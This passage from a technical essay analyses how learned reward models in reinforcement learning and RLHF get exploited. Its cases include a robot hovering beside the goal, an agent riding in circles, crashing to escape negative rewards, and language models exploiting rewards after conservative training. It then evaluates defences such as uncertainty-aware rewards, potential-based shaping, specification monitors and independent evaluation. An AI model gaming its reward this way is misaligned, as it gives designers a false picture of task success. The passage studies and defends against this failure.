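UARM's reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward instead of a single value. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the true reward falls below 90% of the time. The training loss for this quantile is 0.9 for each unit by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. UARM uses the median as the reward. Conformal calibration then turns the quantiles into intervals. It uses a held-out 20% of the training data to choose how many neighbouring quantile ranges to join so that the intervals contain the true score at least 90% of the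 time.

A wide interval means an unreliable reward. UARM converts the width for answer i into a noise variance Nᵢ and calculates the advantage as

Aᵢ = S / (S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̄) / √S

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and S is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. Suppose Nᵢ is 100 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because r̄ still includes the unreliable 20. If r̄ gave less weight to uncertain rewards in the same way, it would be about 6, and the useful answer would get a positive advantage.

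Pan and colleagues also seem to convert width to noise incorrectly. They divide the full width by a factor meant for half the width, which makes the noise variance four times too large if errors are normal.

UARM was compared with 12 other uncertainty methods on three datasets. Each method selected the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty, and the table shows R², the share of the variance in the true scores that the predictions explained.

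| Dataset | Half chosen at random | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM was best on all three, though by a small margin on the first two. These results only show how well it predicts scores for existing answers. Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no results from training a policy and leave most of that evaluation to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data, which is when exploitation is most likely.

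The conformal step would be difficult with five demonstrations, because a 90% guarantee requires holding out at least nine whole demonstrations. With specifications, a program could score the current policy's attempts, and the designer could calibrate on those instead.

### Rewarding progress instead of levels

A cautious reward can still pay a robot to wait next to the goal, since the states there may be well known and correctly labelled. Potential-based reward shaping removes this incentive by rewarding changes in a state's value rather than the value itself. For a transition from s to s′, it adds

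F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. In 1998, researchers had found that an agent rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal could learn to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to rewards that are not differences of a potential.

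Over an episode of T steps, all the potentials cancel except the first and last:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

In the earlier waiting example, hovering next to the goal for 50 steps returned 16.6 and finishing at once returned 1. Suppose the task reward is instead 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and the learned reward is used as the potential, with 0.9 next to the goal and 0 at the end of the episode. Finishing at once then returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Each step of hovering gives a reward of −0.045, and finishing after 50 such steps returns −0.82.

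The factor γ in the formula is necessary. With plain differences, moving from a potential of 0.8 to 0.9 and back earns 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the robot can repeat this indefinitely. With γ, the same loop loses 0.078.

Potential-based shaping also makes overestimates much less harmful, because even a wrong potential preserves the order of the policies (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). A wrong potential can slow down learning, but it doesn't make a bad policy optimal.

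The drawback is that the learned reward no longer defines the task, so something else must, such as a reward of 1 when the specification is satisfied. Preferences that only the demonstrations contain, such as slowing down near people, can then speed up learning but can't change the best policy. For the cube, this drawback seems worth accepting, because the specification already defines success and the robot mainly needs guidance on reaching and grasping.

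Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the designer has to explicitly set a learned potential to zero at the end of an episode, since regression won't do this by itself.

Bahrpeyma also warns about replay buffers, a concern for AL-STL because it refits the reward in every cycle. Suppose a refit raises all potentials by 0.5. If the program recomputes only Φ(s′) for a stored step and keeps the old Φ(s), the step's reward rises by almost 0.5 even though the step itself has not changed. Recomputing both potentials with the same model avoids this error, although the learning target still changes with each refit.

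### Raw robustness is not shaping

In their original paper on LfD-STL, Puranic and colleagues write that adding robustness to the reward at every step behaves like potential-based shaping, "thereby preserving optimality". In his dissertation, Puranic repeats the comparison but leaves out the claim about optimality.

The original claim is wrong in general, because the algorithm adds levels, while the theorem covers differences. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.95. It can take a 5-step route with a safety margin of 0.1 or a 10-step route with a margin of 0.5.

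| Reward | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Arrival plus robustness at every step | 1.27 | 4.64 |

Adding robustness to the reward reverses the choice of route. Some designers would prefer the wider margin, but that preference changes the task. The longer route also gains reward just by taking more steps.

The claim holds in the special case where the margin is always 0.3 and episodes never end, because adding 0.3 per step is then the same as shaping with a constant potential of −6. If episodes can end, the potential must be zero at the end of each episode, so the equivalence fails.

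A designer could repair the algorithm by setting the potential to the smallest margin so far. That margin depends on history, so the state would have to include it. The repaired version would preserve the best policy, so it would give the robot no lasting incentive to keep a wider margin. A designer who wants that incentive has to include it in the task reward, for example by adding the robustness once at the end of the episode.

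### Checking the specification during training

LfD-STL also ends an episode as soon as the trajectory violates a hard specification. This works even if the learned reward is high at an obstacle, because the monitor computes the violation from the robot's state, not the reward model. The policy can't collect more of the mistaken reward after the first collision.

Monitoring works best for rules of the form "always φ", since one bad step is enough to prove a violation. Other rules take longer to decide. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore use a robustness interval, which contains every score that the finished trajectory could still get. If the closest a cube has come to its target is 2 units, the score for "eventually within 0.5" is somewhere between −1.5 and 0.5. Because the score could still become positive, the monitor can't report a violation until time runs out. A program that treated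 the current −1.5 as final would end every episode at the first step.

Ending the episode after a violation discourages violations only if continuing would yield a higher return. When most rewards are negative, crashing can yield the higher return, as in the earlier grid example. A large enough penalty for the violation itself solves this. If every step's reward is at least −1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the discounted return from continuing is at least −20, so a penalty above 20 always makes crashing the worse choice.

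The monitor misses anything the specification leaves out, such as a car's speed at the goal. It can also miss a brief collision that happens between two measurements. Puranic and colleagues report that LfD-STL explored less than ordinary Q-learning on FrozenLake, but they changed the reward and added the monitor at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

### Fresh labels and familiar states

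Labelling the policy's own attempts corrects the reward model's overestimates after the policy finds them. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, exploitation persisted only when the reward model no longer received such labels. The new data must include failures, but AL-STL's strategic merge discards low-scoring attempts. It would be better to keep these in a separate set for fitting the reward, even if they never enter the frontier.

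Specifications make these labels quick to compute. According to Puranic and colleagues, the time needed to infer rewards grows only polynomially with the length of the specification, and a program can score attempts as fast as the simulator produces them. A person who spent 30 seconds rating each of the cube policy's 200,000 attempts would need almost 1,700 hours, so people can rate only a small selection.

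But a program that scores new attempts with a flawed specification repeats the flaw, as in the earlier example of the mistyped distance to obstacles. People can reveal the flaw by reviewing a small number of attempts. If 5% of attempts pass too close to an obstacle, a person who watches 60 randomly chosen attempts has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

Keeping the policy near the demonstrated states prevents it from exploiting some overestimates of the reward. This keeps C small in the error bound from the previous section, so a low regression error gives a stronger guarantee. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers whose internal features are far from those of the reference data, and shows that this is closely related to an uncertainty penalty. Similarly, the standard deviation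 of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel grows with distance from the labelled states, so penalising uncertainty also penalises distance.

A strong penalty on unfamiliar states also limits improvement, and could have prevented the cube policy from learning to push the cube. Caution early in training does not always prevent exploitation later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited the reward more when they later trained on their own answers. A designer who relaxes the penalty partway through training should therefore check for exploitation again.

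### Evaluating the final policy

None of these methods guarantees that the policy does what the designer wanted, so the final test needs a measure that was not used in training. AL-STL uses robustness throughout training, so a high robustness score at the end mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

Evaluating a policy with a different score computed from the same formula is only a partly independent check. Bozkurt and colleagues train on reward machines and use robustness only for evaluation and comparison, because robustness depends on history and doesn't suit long tasks as a per-step reward. Evaluating with robustness can reveal a problem with the reward machine but not a mistake in the formula, since the reward machine and the robustness score both come from it. Puranic notes that he checks his policies against the specifications only empirically and that formal verification would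 be ideal. Even formal verification would not find a requirement missing from the specifications.

Better measures come from outside the specification. For the driving task, a designer could record the car's speed at the goal and its sharpest braking. For the Panda reaching task, the simulator's success test would be enough, since it is stricter than the specification. People who have not seen the specification could also watch random attempts and describe anything they would not want a real robot to do.

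The number of trials limits what such a test can establish. If a policy causes no collisions in 100 trials, its true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. The designer also must not have used the test's measure in any earlier decision. If the designer picks one of 25 saved policies by its speed at the goal, that policy must then be tested in new trials with a different measure.
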